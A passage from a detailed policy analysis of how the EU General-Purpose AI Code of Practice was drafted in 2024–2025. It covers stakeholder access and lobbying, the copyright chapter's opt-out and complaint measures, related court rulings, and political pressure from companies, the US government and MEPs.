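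The AI Office used the chairs' own document to express reservations about defining systemic risk in the code. In an "information box from the AI Office" above the second draft's list of risks, it explained that the term "systemic risk" must have the same meaning for all providers, including those that do not sign the code, and that parts of the list "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines". The legal argument is reasonable, since a voluntary code is an odd place to define a term that applies to every provider. But the Act calls for a code to identify the types of systemic risk, and moving parts of the list to guidelines would have transferred that decision from the chairs to the Commission. The list stayed in the third draft as an appendix. Its contents changed several times, more because of outside pressure than procedure.

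### Who answers for the code

Observers disagree about who had the most influence on the text. *Regulating AI Agents* treats the code as a form of industry self-regulation and finds that companies shaped it significantly. Ebers describes a top-down exercise led by academics, while Goethe University stresses the role of the European Commission. The Commission announced in July 2025 that it had "received" a text developed by 13 independent experts.

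Peukert has argued that the method blurs responsibility. Formally, the chairs proposed a text, the providers signed it, and the Commission and the AI Board approved it. Nobody controlled all three steps, and nobody held a formal vote. He adds that this order is misleading, because the text of 10 July already took account of what each party would refuse to accept. Otherwise they could not have completed the signing and the approval within three weeks. Any of them can therefore blame the others for an unpopular rule. Peukert was a drafter himself, and his argument assigns the drafters less responsibility, but it is consistent with the published sequence of events.

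He also sees a benefit in this arrangement, because a text that independent experts, companies, the Commission and the member states all support has fairly solid legitimacy, even if nobody can say exactly who decided what. Caroli had gone further before the third draft, warning that a code made "against" industry would have no legitimacy. She wanted the drafters to seek consensus as standards bodies do.

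The agreement covered only those who could have stopped the code or made it useless. Rightsholders and civil society groups could comment on every draft, but the code did not need their signature or approval. The member states' steering group on general-purpose AI first met on 27 November 2024, after the first draft was out, and the states' role in the drafting remained largely advisory. Companies also had reasons to sign a text they disliked, including the threat of rules imposed by the Commission.

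Agreement also does not settle who must explain or correct a rule that turns out badly. The chairs have finished their task, and until 2030 they may not discuss the details of the drafting without permission. A signatory can reply that it only accepted the code it was offered. The Commission cannot deny responsibility as easily as Peukert's argument implies, because it found the code adequate, enforces the duties behind it and can start a revision. Under the Digital Omnibus, it will also assess future codes alone, so it will be clearly responsible for at least the decision to accept them.

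It is still much harder to tell who is responsible for a particular rule. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, praises the process as transparent and inclusive and calls it a "playbook for democratically making decisions about AI". But it also asks the AI Office to work with the chairs on a public report about how they designed the code. The report would cover which meetings should be open and how drafters can deal with lobbying by powerful companies.

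## Who could speak to the drafters, and how often

The chairs could accept or reject any suggestion, so participants had good reason to explain theirs in person. Everyone the AI Office admitted could comment on the drafts in writing, but only the companies that develop models had regular discussions with the chairs. In April 2025, two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, argued that this arrangement had helped large American companies weaken the code.

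| Channel | Who could use it | How often | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comments | All admitted participants | After each of the three drafts | Rate and criticise the measures |
| Working group meetings and plenaries | All admitted participants | 18 meetings | Submit questions, vote on them and, if invited, speak |
| Provider workshops | Model providers | Four rounds, October 2024 to March 2025 | Discuss the code directly with the chairs |
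| Civil society workshop | Civil society groups | Once, after the third draft | Discuss the third draft |
| Bilateral meetings | Anyone who asked, if a chair agreed | Not public | Talk to a chair in private |

### Rules for taking part

Anyone could answer the public consultation in the summer of 2024, but after that, participants needed the AI Office's approval. The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest to participate in the drawing-up* (2024), which also set the criteria for chairs, admitted organisations only if they appeared in the EU's Transparency Register, a public database of lobbyists. Industry associations and civil society groups also had to show that the code affected their members or their work, for instance through their articles of association.

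Civil society and rightsholder organisations also had to represent a wider group. The AI Office advised an organisation that spoke only for itself, such as a single publisher, to work through an association. A company that judged that it met the Act's definition of a provider could send evidence and then attend the provider workshops in its own name. Google and Microsoft could therefore each take part directly, while many publishers had to share a representative. The AI Office has not said whether it turned any applicants away.

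### How many people took part

Published figures for participation range from nearly 400 to more than 1,400, mainly because they count different things. *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory's report on its joint investigation with LobbyControl, gives more than 1,000 expressions of interest and nearly 400 approved organisations. The European Commission counted nearly 1,000 attendees at the opening plenary, which is compatible with the report's figures because an organisation could send several people and academics joined as individuals. The Commission's March 2025 figure of around 1,000 included member states' representatives and outside observers, so the number of ordinary participants was somewhat lower.

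The highest figure, "1400+ Stakeholders", comes from the AI Office's farewell message to participants. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, received the message and reproduces it in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission wrote "over 1,000" in its press release on the same day. The larger number probably includes everyone who joined at any point in the ten months, but the AI Office gave no breakdown.

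Far fewer people were active. The first draft received 354 written responses, about one for every three participants, though some represented whole organisations. The general feedback form then received about 230 answers on the second draft and 160 on the third.

Industry, including small firms that build on other companies' models, made up roughly 20% of participants, according to Caroli's CSIS analysis.

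### How the plenaries worked

The meetings took place online. In each of the three rounds, the four working groups met separately before a plenary. The first round ran from 18 to 22 November 2024, according to the European Commission. Participants therefore had only a few days to read the draft before discussing it.

A notice that accompanied that draft, *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, promised that a "balanced set of stakeholders" would speak and that everyone else could take part interactively. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for their favourites. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though some sources said that the organisers would still sidestep controversial questions. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation,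 said that the meetings had no chat function and that listeners could not unmute themselves and could react to speakers only with emojis.

Some filter was unavoidable with so many participants. But voting favours questions that many people share, and a drafter may learn more from an objection that only a few specialists understand. Voting also helps groups that can organise support. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up to find allies. The voting did not obviously help the model providers, since academics and individual experts heavily outnumbered them.

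Participants who wanted to speak sometimes had to apply before they had seen the document under discussion. The third draft was already late when it arrived without notice. Such delays are hardest on organisations with one or two people following the whole process, as many civil society groups had. The companies also disliked the pace, and CCIA, a technology industry association, criticised a "rushed process" in the headline of its statement *EU's GPAI Code* (2024).

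### Workshops and private meetings

The chairs first met the providers on 23 October 2024, three weeks before they published any text. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs planned to lead the discussion with questions based, for instance, on the providers' answers to the consultation. The Commission later named both the workshop and the consultation as bases for the first draft. The other participants had attended the opening plenary by then, but had no comparable discussion of what the draft should contain.

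The timetable also favoured the providers in the second round. Written comments were due by 15 January 2025, and the working groups met that week. The provider workshops followed in the week of 20 January, according to the European Commission, so companies could respond to other participants' objections after the written deadline. The next plenary was on 27 January. In March, the last workshops again came a week after the working groups, but everyone could still send comments until the end of the month.

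Corporate Europe Observatory obtained a list of the companies that the AI Office had reportedly invited. Fifteen were American, nearly half of the total, which implies a little over 30 companies. The American companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the European ones included France's Mistral AI and Finland's SiloAI. If everyone had an equal turn in a two-hour meeting, a group of 30 companies would get four minutes each, while a group of the roughly 350 other organisations would get about twenty seconds each.

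The AI Office promised all participants minutes of the workshops, and later specified that these would be "high-level". The discussions took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, so the minutes would have shown the providers' arguments without linking them to particular companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received them. Some minutes seem to exist, since a researcher who later requested documents from the Commission referred to five sets of workshop minutes that the Commission held.

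Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop. They got one after the third draft, and van der Geest recalled that the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. The chairs could also meet anyone who requested a conversation, but a company with a full-time policy team in Brussels could use this option more easily than a writers' association.

Private access may have mattered most towards the end, when the public had no new draft to read. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of favouring a few leading American companies with bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz was a principal adviser at the Commission until that year, so he may have had good sources. But the article does not name any company that saw the text or explain the basis for the claim.

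*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, offers some support for the broader complaint. Experts from the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission became much less transparent around the time of the third draft. The two analysts still concluded that the Commission had managed the process skilfully "for the most part". They thank experts from the think tank Pour Demain and from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted people from both organisations, so the two accounts may draw partly on the same sources.

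### What the investigation could establish

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their findings on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers, including some that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. The participants they named came from Article 19, the European Writers' Council, Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute. The Writers' Council confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that it had spoken to the investigators. None of the people quoted by name was a chair or worked for a model provider, and most belonged to organisations that wanted stricter rules.

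This does not make the investigators' account of the meetings unreliable, since they sat in the plenaries and their description of the format matches the AI Office's announcements. But they did not attend the provider workshops, so they could report who was on the list but not what the companies said or how the chairs replied. They also did not establish how many bilateral meetings took place or whether civil society groups had asked for any.

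The Commission did not reply to the investigators before publication. Afterwards, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part on equal terms and by the same routes (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His statement is accurate for the written comments and the plenaries, but not for the process as a whole, because the AI Office's plan had included workshops for providers alone from the start.

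### The case for hearing providers separately

A better defence is that Article 56(3) lets providers "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas other stakeholders may only "support" the process. The AI Office cited the article when it announced the workshops. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thought the arrangement could count as a compromise, because the AI Office had given the providers direct access but had also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

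The chairs also had practical reasons to consult providers. Only providers can sign the code, and the duties behind it fall on them alone. They also know how their models work and which tests their staff can carry out, and requiring a test that no laboratory could perform would have protected nobody.

These reasons justify meetings with providers, but they don't explain why other groups had so few. Article 56 does not require the AI Office to limit anyone's time with the drafters, so the office could have held a civil society workshop in every round without reducing the companies' time. The argument from expertise is also stronger for some subjects than for others. A provider knows most about securing its own model, but an author may know more about whether a web crawler has ignored a notice reserving rights. The company best placed to judge whether a safeguard is feasible may also save money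 by convincing the chairs that it isn't.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained of the opposite imbalance, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Caroli also warned that civil society and independent experts substantially outnumbered industry. They were right about the numbers, and this put the companies at a disadvantage in the plenaries, where votes determined which questions the chairs were likely to answer. But the chairs decided what went into the code, and the providers could reason with them in a much smaller group.

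Some of those outside the workshops thought staying involved was pointless. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, left the process and denounced "the exorbitant weight of industry", according to *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025). Other groups stayed because they feared the rules would be weaker without them, though one representative worried that their presence let the companies "rubber stamp" the result.

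### Did access change the text?

The AI Office's own documents show that providers had more access to the drafters than other participants did, but it is much harder to show that this changed the code.

The most specific evidence concerns how the code classified discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs divided risks into systemic risks, which providers had to assess, and "additional risks for consideration", which were in effect optional. Google and Microsoft argued in their lobby papers, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the optional group. The chairs moved it there in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies coordinated and "got their way".

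The coordination seems clear, but its link to the workshops does not. The papers that the investigators saw had been sent to member states, and any well-organised lobby group could have done that. The chairs may also have had a legal reason for the change. Discrimination may not count as a risk specific to the most capable models, because much simpler software can discriminate too.

The chairs later dropped the division into two groups, a change that Torchio and Goodger welcomed. Providers must now also consider whether risks outside the named list are systemic. But discrimination is still not on that list, so Google and Microsoft kept part of what they had asked for. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add it.

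Google's own statement is some evidence that the text moved in its direction. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began", and thanked the drafters for the chance to comment. It was still concerned that the code could slow down AI in Europe. Having decided to sign, Google had a reason to present the result as an improvement, but its comparison fits the softer copyright wording that the chairs adopted in the third draft.

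Other changes went against the companies. The chairs had already discussed the code with providers before the second draft, yet CCIA complained that the draft revived ideas EU lawmakers had rejected, such as mandatory third-party assessment. According to CSIS, the chairs also asked for much more information about training data, including how a provider had acquired the rights to it, as rightsholders had demanded. In the final text, they kept external evaluation of the riskiest models but removed protection for whistleblowers. Providers had privileged access throughout, so that access alone cannot explain changes in both directions.

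Comparing drafts can still miss some of the providers' influence. If a company persuaded the chairs in October 2024 to leave out a measure, that measure would not appear in any draft, and outsiders would never know the chairs had considered it. The early workshop made such influence possible, though there is no direct evidence that it occurred. The chairs also had other reasons to make concessions in 2025, including public campaigns against the drafts and the risk that major companies would refuse to sign.

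Minutes and written submissions could settle some of these questions. A researcher asked the Commission for both in December 2025. The Commission held hundreds of submissions but asked him to narrow his request to 15 documents. It later sent several batches of files.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about alleged conflicts of interest among the consultants hired to assist the AI Office (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The complaint did not concern access to the chairs. The two groups said that the Commission had not responded to their earlier criticism (Table.Media, 2025, *GPAI Code of Conduct*). No decision on the complaint appears to be public.

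The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, later described three ongoing inquiries into AI (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). One involves the code. Anjinho opened it on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*), after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code allowed exemptions from the Act's rules on recording energy consumption. The other two concern the development of AI standards and the use of AI by experts who assess applications for EU funding.

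Nobody seems to have investigated access to the drafters. The European Writers' Council had complained privately about the "rushed procedure", but it addressed the complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, whose own department ran the process.

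## The copyright chapter and the two law professors who wrote it

Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, the only lawyers among the thirteen chairs, wrote the copyright chapter. Their rules affect two groups with opposed interests: companies that copy large parts of the web to train their models, and the authors, publishers and musicians who own much of what is on it.

A few months before his appointment, Peukert analysed the relevant duty in an article, *Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). He explained that the EU legislature had merged two different types of law, and examined whom the copyright duties bind and how authorities can enforce them. He has since lectured on what the finished chapter means for copyright law, giving his own views, which Castets-Renard may not share.

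### A duty with little content

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a copyright policy that enables them to identify and respect reservations of rights, using state-of-the-art technologies. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the Act does not specify what else the policy must contain.

Under EU copyright law, anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Training a model involves a lot of copying, since the developer first has to download the texts and images. The most important exception for developers is in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It permits text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information". The developer must have lawful access to the work, and the owner must not have reserved the right to mine it. For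 content publicly available online, the owner can make this reservation, usually called an opt-out, by "machine-readable means".

The directive is older than ChatGPT, so lawyers have disagreed about whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. In a lecture in Kraków, *The relationship between the AI Act and EU copyright law*, Peukert (2026) cited the AI Act as evidence that it can. The Act requires providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if the directive's text and data mining exception never covered training.

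*Copyright vs. AI in the European Union* (2026), Peukert's second lecture, given in Tokyo, describes three layers of rules. Copyright law forbids using a work without permission or an exception, Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to comply with copyright law, and the code explains how to set up a policy for doing so. A company can therefore keep every commitment in the chapter and still lose a copyright case, and the chapter's first recital warns signatories of this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that signatories must also check their policy against national law, because each of the 27 member states has its own version of the EU rules.

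### The five measures

The final chapter has one commitment, to draw up and carry out a copyright policy, and five measures specifying what the policy must include.

Under Measure 1.1, the signatory writes its copyright policy down in one document and makes named parts of the company responsible for it. The second draft also required signatories to publish a summary of the policy, but since the third draft the code has only encouraged this.

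Under Measure 1.2, signatories may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers when they crawl the web. They must also exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The drafters changed the test for these sites several times. The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, gave the Commission's piracy watch list as an example. The second referred to "widely known" piracy websites, and the third required a finding by a court or authority. This last change narrowed the duty but made it much easier to tell which sites it covers.

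Measure 1.3 concerns opt-outs.

Measure 1.4 covers what a model produces. A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them, for instance when a user asks for song lyrics. Signatories commit to using "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing output, and to banning infringing uses in their terms. Providers of open-source models only have to alert users to the ban in the model's documentation. The final version is stricter than the third draft, which called for "reasonable efforts" and covered only models that infringed repeatedly.

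Measure 1.5 gives rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain. The first draft only encouraged companies to accept complaints. The second, which the European Commission published in December 2024, let rightsholders complain that a company had used a specific work without authorisation, although small and medium-sized companies were exempt. Since the third draft, complaints have had to concern a breach of the chapter's commitments, which is harder for an author to identify. The final text also requires signatories to deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

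The drafts also contained a measure on data that a provider gets from someone else. Under the second draft, signatories were to seek assurances that a dataset complied with copyright law, check whether these were plausible and, if the assurances were insufficient, examine random samples. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) reduced this to reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had obeyed opt-outs in one common format. They dropped the measure from the final text, which says only that copyright law still applies to material that third parties have crawled.

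### How an opt-out works

A newspaper publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI training can put a plain text file called robots.txt in the main directory of its website. The file names one or more crawlers, the programs that companies use to fetch web pages automatically, and lists the parts of the site they should not visit. The publisher can ask one company's crawler to avoid only its archive, or ask all crawlers to avoid the whole site. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a specification for these files.

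Publishers need to know what the crawlers are called, so signatories commit to publishing information about the crawlers they use and how these treat robots.txt. They also commit to notifying rightsholders automatically when the information changes, for example through a web feed. Otherwise, a small publisher might learn of a new crawler only after it had copied the publisher's site.

The signatory's crawler must read the file and follow its instructions. This part of Measure 1.3 is unconditional. Compliance is fairly easy to check if the crawler identifies itself accurately, because a website's records show which pages each crawler has requested.

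But robots.txt covers only the site it is on. If another website republishes one of the newspaper's photographs, the newspaper's robots.txt does not protect the copy. A reservation embedded in the image file could stay with the copy, and Measure 1.3 mentions such metadata as an example of other signals crawlers may have to obey. Signatories have to follow such a signal only if a European or international standards body has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level.

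It is not clear that any signal has passed this test. According to SCL (2025), a British society for technology law, the Commission began consulting in December 2025 on which protocols signatories should follow. In October 2026, the non-profit Creative Commons still listed "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs in *Key Issues* (2026), its submission to another Commission consultation. It also complained that AI developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. For now, the publisher can rely on little besides robots.txt.

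The measure has other limits. It does not require a crawler to recognize a sentence in the website's terms of use such as "we reserve all rights to text and data mining", and the chapter leaves open whether such a sentence is a valid opt-out under copyright law. It also does not require a signatory to delete articles it collected before the publisher put up the file. If a company uses the same crawler for its search engine and for AI training, blocking the crawler may remove the newspaper from search results. The code encourages companies to prevent this but does not require it.

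### From "best efforts" to a firm commitment

The table shows how the drafters changed the main parts of the opt-out measure.

| Version | robots.txt | Other machine-readable signals | Visibility in search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Use only crawlers that follow it | "Best efforts" to comply, in line with widely used industry standards | Signatories will take measures to ensure that an opt-out does no harm |
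| Second draft | Follow it "as a minimum measure" | "Best efforts", in proportion to the company's size | Signatories are encouraged to do so |
| Third draft | Follow it, including later versions | "Best efforts", and only for signals that come from standard-setting or a general agreement | Signatories are encouraged to do so |
| Final text | Follow it, including later versions that the IETF has shown to be workable | Firm commitment, but only for signals that a standards body has adopted or that are widely used and generally agreed | Signatories are encouraged to avoid direct harm |

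As the column on other signals shows, the first two drafts required a company to try to respect any appropriate signal. The final text requires it to comply, but with a much shorter list of signals, and the company can influence that list because providers take part in the talks. Whether rightsholders gained depends on how quickly standards emerge. If several widely used signals are approved, the final wording is clearly better for rightsholders than a promise to try.

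The number of separate requirements also fell. The copyright section had twelve sub-measures in the first draft, eleven measures in the second, six in the third and five in the final version. Part of the reduction came from merging requirements. For instance, the third draft combined the duty to publish information about crawlers with the duty to obey opt-outs.

### What rightsholders objected to

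The Swedish rights alliance Rättighetsalliansen complained in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that the drafters had further diluted the copyright rules and restricted complaints. It was mainly concerned about piracy, arguing that because courts are slow and pirate sites numerous, AI companies could train on practically all books, films, games, music and sports broadcasts by taking them from sites no court had yet ruled on.

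This is a fair reading of the measure, and the final text has the same gap. But the chapter doesn't make such copying legal. The mining exception requires lawful access, and the chapter states that it does not affect copyright law. An owner can still sue a signatory that took a film from an unlisted pirate site. However, the owner can't cite the copying as a breach of the code, and a lawsuit costs far more than a complaint.

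The words "best efforts" caused concern for a similar reason. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) explained that the third draft required providers to consider robots.txt, but only to make best efforts with all other protocols. An owner who had used another protocol would have had to show that the company had not tried hard enough. Peukert and Castets-Renard wrote in their introductory note that the draft kept "core elements" of the earlier versions in a simpler and clearer form. This was true of "best efforts", which had been in the text since November 2024, but their note hardly addressed the complaint about pirate sites. They responded better in July 2025 by removing "best efforts" from the final text.

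Some of the criticism came from people who don't represent rightsholders. Open Future, a think tank that promotes open access to knowledge, asked in *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) why the third draft dealt almost entirely with data from the web, when the Act requires a policy to comply with copyright law as a whole. The drafters made this imbalance worse by dropping the measure on third-party datasets. The Act's duty still covers such datasets, but the chapter has no guidance for providers on how to check the ones they buy.

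Rightsholders have had more success with Parliament, which voted in March 2026 to call for new rules (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). According to Peukert, the resolution proposes that if a provider is not fully transparent, courts should presume it used a given work unless it proves otherwise. He also mentions a proposal for collective licences in each sector, which rightsholders could opt out of. Both ideas go well beyond what a voluntary code could have achieved. Authors can rarely prove what a company copied, a weakness in every version of the chapter that the presumption would address.

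### What providers objected to

Some critics thought the same draft was too strict. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) accepted that models should not reproduce protected works and that developers should not train on pirated content, but called the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright".

The industry association CCIA is more concerned about what the Commission may now do with the opt-out rules. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on the association's blog, Wham (2026) warned that mandatory opt-out mechanisms could be ineffective and make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive. He wants the Commission to support international standardisation instead. The drafters had partly addressed this concern. International standards count under Measure 1.3, and a new version of robots.txt binds signatories only if the IETF has shown that both AI companies and website owners can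 implement it.

The two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief paid for by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the European opt-out as a balanced approach but says it needs standardised, machine-readable reservations to work. Creative Commons also wants a standard. The two sides disagree mainly about who should set it and how soon.

A broader objection is that the code goes beyond the Act. The European Commission replies that the code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. This is legally correct, since a company can refuse to sign. But signatories promise a complaints procedure and a web feed about crawlers, and Article 53 mentions neither. Both are arguably sensible parts of a compliance policy, but a provider could say that a policy without them would also satisfy the Act.

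xAI did not sign this chapter, so it has made none of these promises. According to Peukert, a company in this position has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code. The chapter thus remains the obvious yardstick even for a company that rejected it.

How far the chapter reaches beyond Europe is a harder question. Copyright is territorial, so EU law normally governs only copying in the EU, and many providers train their models elsewhere. Recital 106 of the AI Act nevertheless says that any provider on the EU market should have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which training takes place. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* infers that companies outside the reach of EU copyright law must still respect European opt-outs. Peukert's 2024 article had called this the "maximalist"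 interpretation and contrasted it with a "minimalist" one.

The first two drafts repeated the recital's wording about jurisdiction. Peukert and Castets-Renard left it out of the third draft and the final text, perhaps to avoid taking sides or to shorten the preamble. The omission has a limited effect, because the measures apply to all models that a signatory places on the EU market, with no exception for crawlers that run abroad. An American company that signs therefore agrees to follow robots.txt wherever it trains, whichever interpretation is right. The question remains open for companies that have not signed. In his Kraków lecture, Peukert asked whether the recital could justify applying EU copyright law itself to copying in other countries, but his slides do not give an answer.

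### What courts have said since

No court appears to have ruled on the chapter, but several have dealt with the copyright questions behind it. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg decided in 2025 that LAION had engaged in text and data mining when it compiled a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images. The ruling supports the chapter's premise for collecting training data, but doesn't settle whether the premise holds for training generative models.

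A regional court in Munich took a stricter view in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI. It found that a model which has memorised protected works contains copies of them, and that the provider is directly liable for infringing output. In *Getty v Stability AI*, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about whether a model contains copies. If the Munich view prevails, good safeguards under Measure 1.4 will not be enough to protect a signatory, because the model itself would already contain infringing copies.

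The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court concerns Google's chatbot Gemini. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, alleges that Google used its articles both to train the models behind Gemini and to answer users' questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he concluded that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. His opinion supports the drafters' approach, since they based Measure 1.3 on the same assumption.

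However, he also advised the Court not to answer the questions on training, because nothing showed that Google had used Like Company's articles for that purpose. He adds in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled. If they follow his advice, they will leave the chapter's central assumption unconfirmed.

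Szpunar was more critical of chatbots that fetch articles from the web while answering a question. In his view, this may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The company behind the chatbot is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective countermeasures. The code has similar rules on paywalls and safeguards, but they concern the collection and reproduction of training data. The chapter would therefore offer little help to a newspaper that loses readers to AI summaries of today's news, and the AI Office could consider addressing this at the next review.

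Peukert wants courts to consider the AI rules when interpreting copyright law. He argues that, because EU law should be consistent, training can count as permitted mining, a model is not an infringing copy of its training data, and providers are liable for infringing output only if they failed to take adequate precautions. He also concludes that only technical protocols that crawlers can read are "machine-readable", so a sentence in a website's terms would not count. He cites Measures 1.3 and 1.4 in support.

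His argument is stronger where it relies on the Act, which the Council and Parliament adopted, than where it relies on the code. He helped write the measures he cites from the code, and its copyright chapter leaves the interpretation of copyright law to the courts. A judge who accepted the argument from the code would let a voluntary document limit the rights of authors who never agreed to it. The Munich court's findings on memorised works and direct liability already contradict two of his conclusions.

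### What difference the lawyers made

Peukert and Castets-Renard kept close to the statutes. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 follow the two conditions of the mining exception, lawful access and respect for opt-outs, and reuse much of the directive's wording. A company's lawyers can trace most of the text to provisions they already know. The chapter is much harder for a web developer or a novelist to use than the transparency form, and its key sentence on opt-out signals is about a hundred words long.

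Legal training also gave the drafters a way to compromise. Where rightsholders and companies could not agree, for example on whether written terms are a valid opt-out, the chapter states that it does not affect the copyright owner's rights and leaves the question to the courts. Neither side had to give up its position, but the chapter therefore offers the least guidance on the points that were most in dispute.

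The effect of the drafters' profession is hard to separate from that of their subject. They could build on copyright directives and years of case law, while their colleagues had to write rules on systemic risk from a single article of the Act. A computer scientist would have had to respect the same directives, but might have said more about how to check a purchased dataset or test whether a model has memorised a text. The chapter requires safeguards against memorised output but does not say how a company should measure whether they work.

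## Pressure on the drafters from companies, governments and parliamentarians in 2025

Besides copyright, the code's rules on systemic risk were also disputed in 2025, including by the US government and the MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act. Meta, Google and the Trump administration wanted lighter rules, while the MEPs, journalists and civil society groups accused the drafters of having already weakened them. Most of these demands reached the chairs between February and July, while they were writing the third draft and the final text.

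### February: Meta's threat and the speech in Paris

Participants had until 15 January to comment on the second draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, lists objections to detailed technical documentation, six-monthly reviews of a company's safety framework and strict rules on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It also opposes the "non-restrictive" access that the draft would give outside evaluators after a model's release, and recommends alternatives such as bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws.

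On 4 February, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said at a company event in Brussels that the code was "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models, of which Meta was then a leading developer.

Kaplan said that Meta would not sign the code in its present form, as Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli report in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. Some later coverage left out this condition, which gave the drafters a reason to change the text. Kaplan added that the new US administration was ready to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure it understood "what we experience". The same month, a Google executive told Politico that the code's requirements on copyright and third-party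 testing went too far.

A week after Kaplan's speech, US Vice President JD Vance warned European countries at the AI Action Summit in Paris that "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies" would be a "terrible mistake" (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). The warning covered European technology regulation in general, so it is weak evidence of a demand about any particular measure in the code. But it gave the Commission reason to think that a dispute with Meta or Google might become one with Washington.

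### March: the negotiators' letter

The third draft came out on 11 March. Some industry bodies said that "serious issues remain" and called the external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The sharpest protests, however, came from people who thought the text was now too lenient.

Organisations representing journalists, writers and literary translators wrote to Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, and to the AI Board on 21 March. They called the code's direction "toxic" and "industry-friendly" (European Federation of Journalists, *Not fit for purpose*, 2025). A week later, Fortune (2025) quoted a coalition of film, book, music and journalism groups that preferred no code to the "fundamentally flawed third draft".

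A letter from the Act's negotiators carried more legal and political weight. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had been one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, signed it first. The other signatories included the MEPs who had followed the law for the main political groups that supported it, and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council, according to De La Feld. Meyer and De La Feld date the letter to Tuesday 25 March, but Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven MEPs sent it at the end of the previous week.

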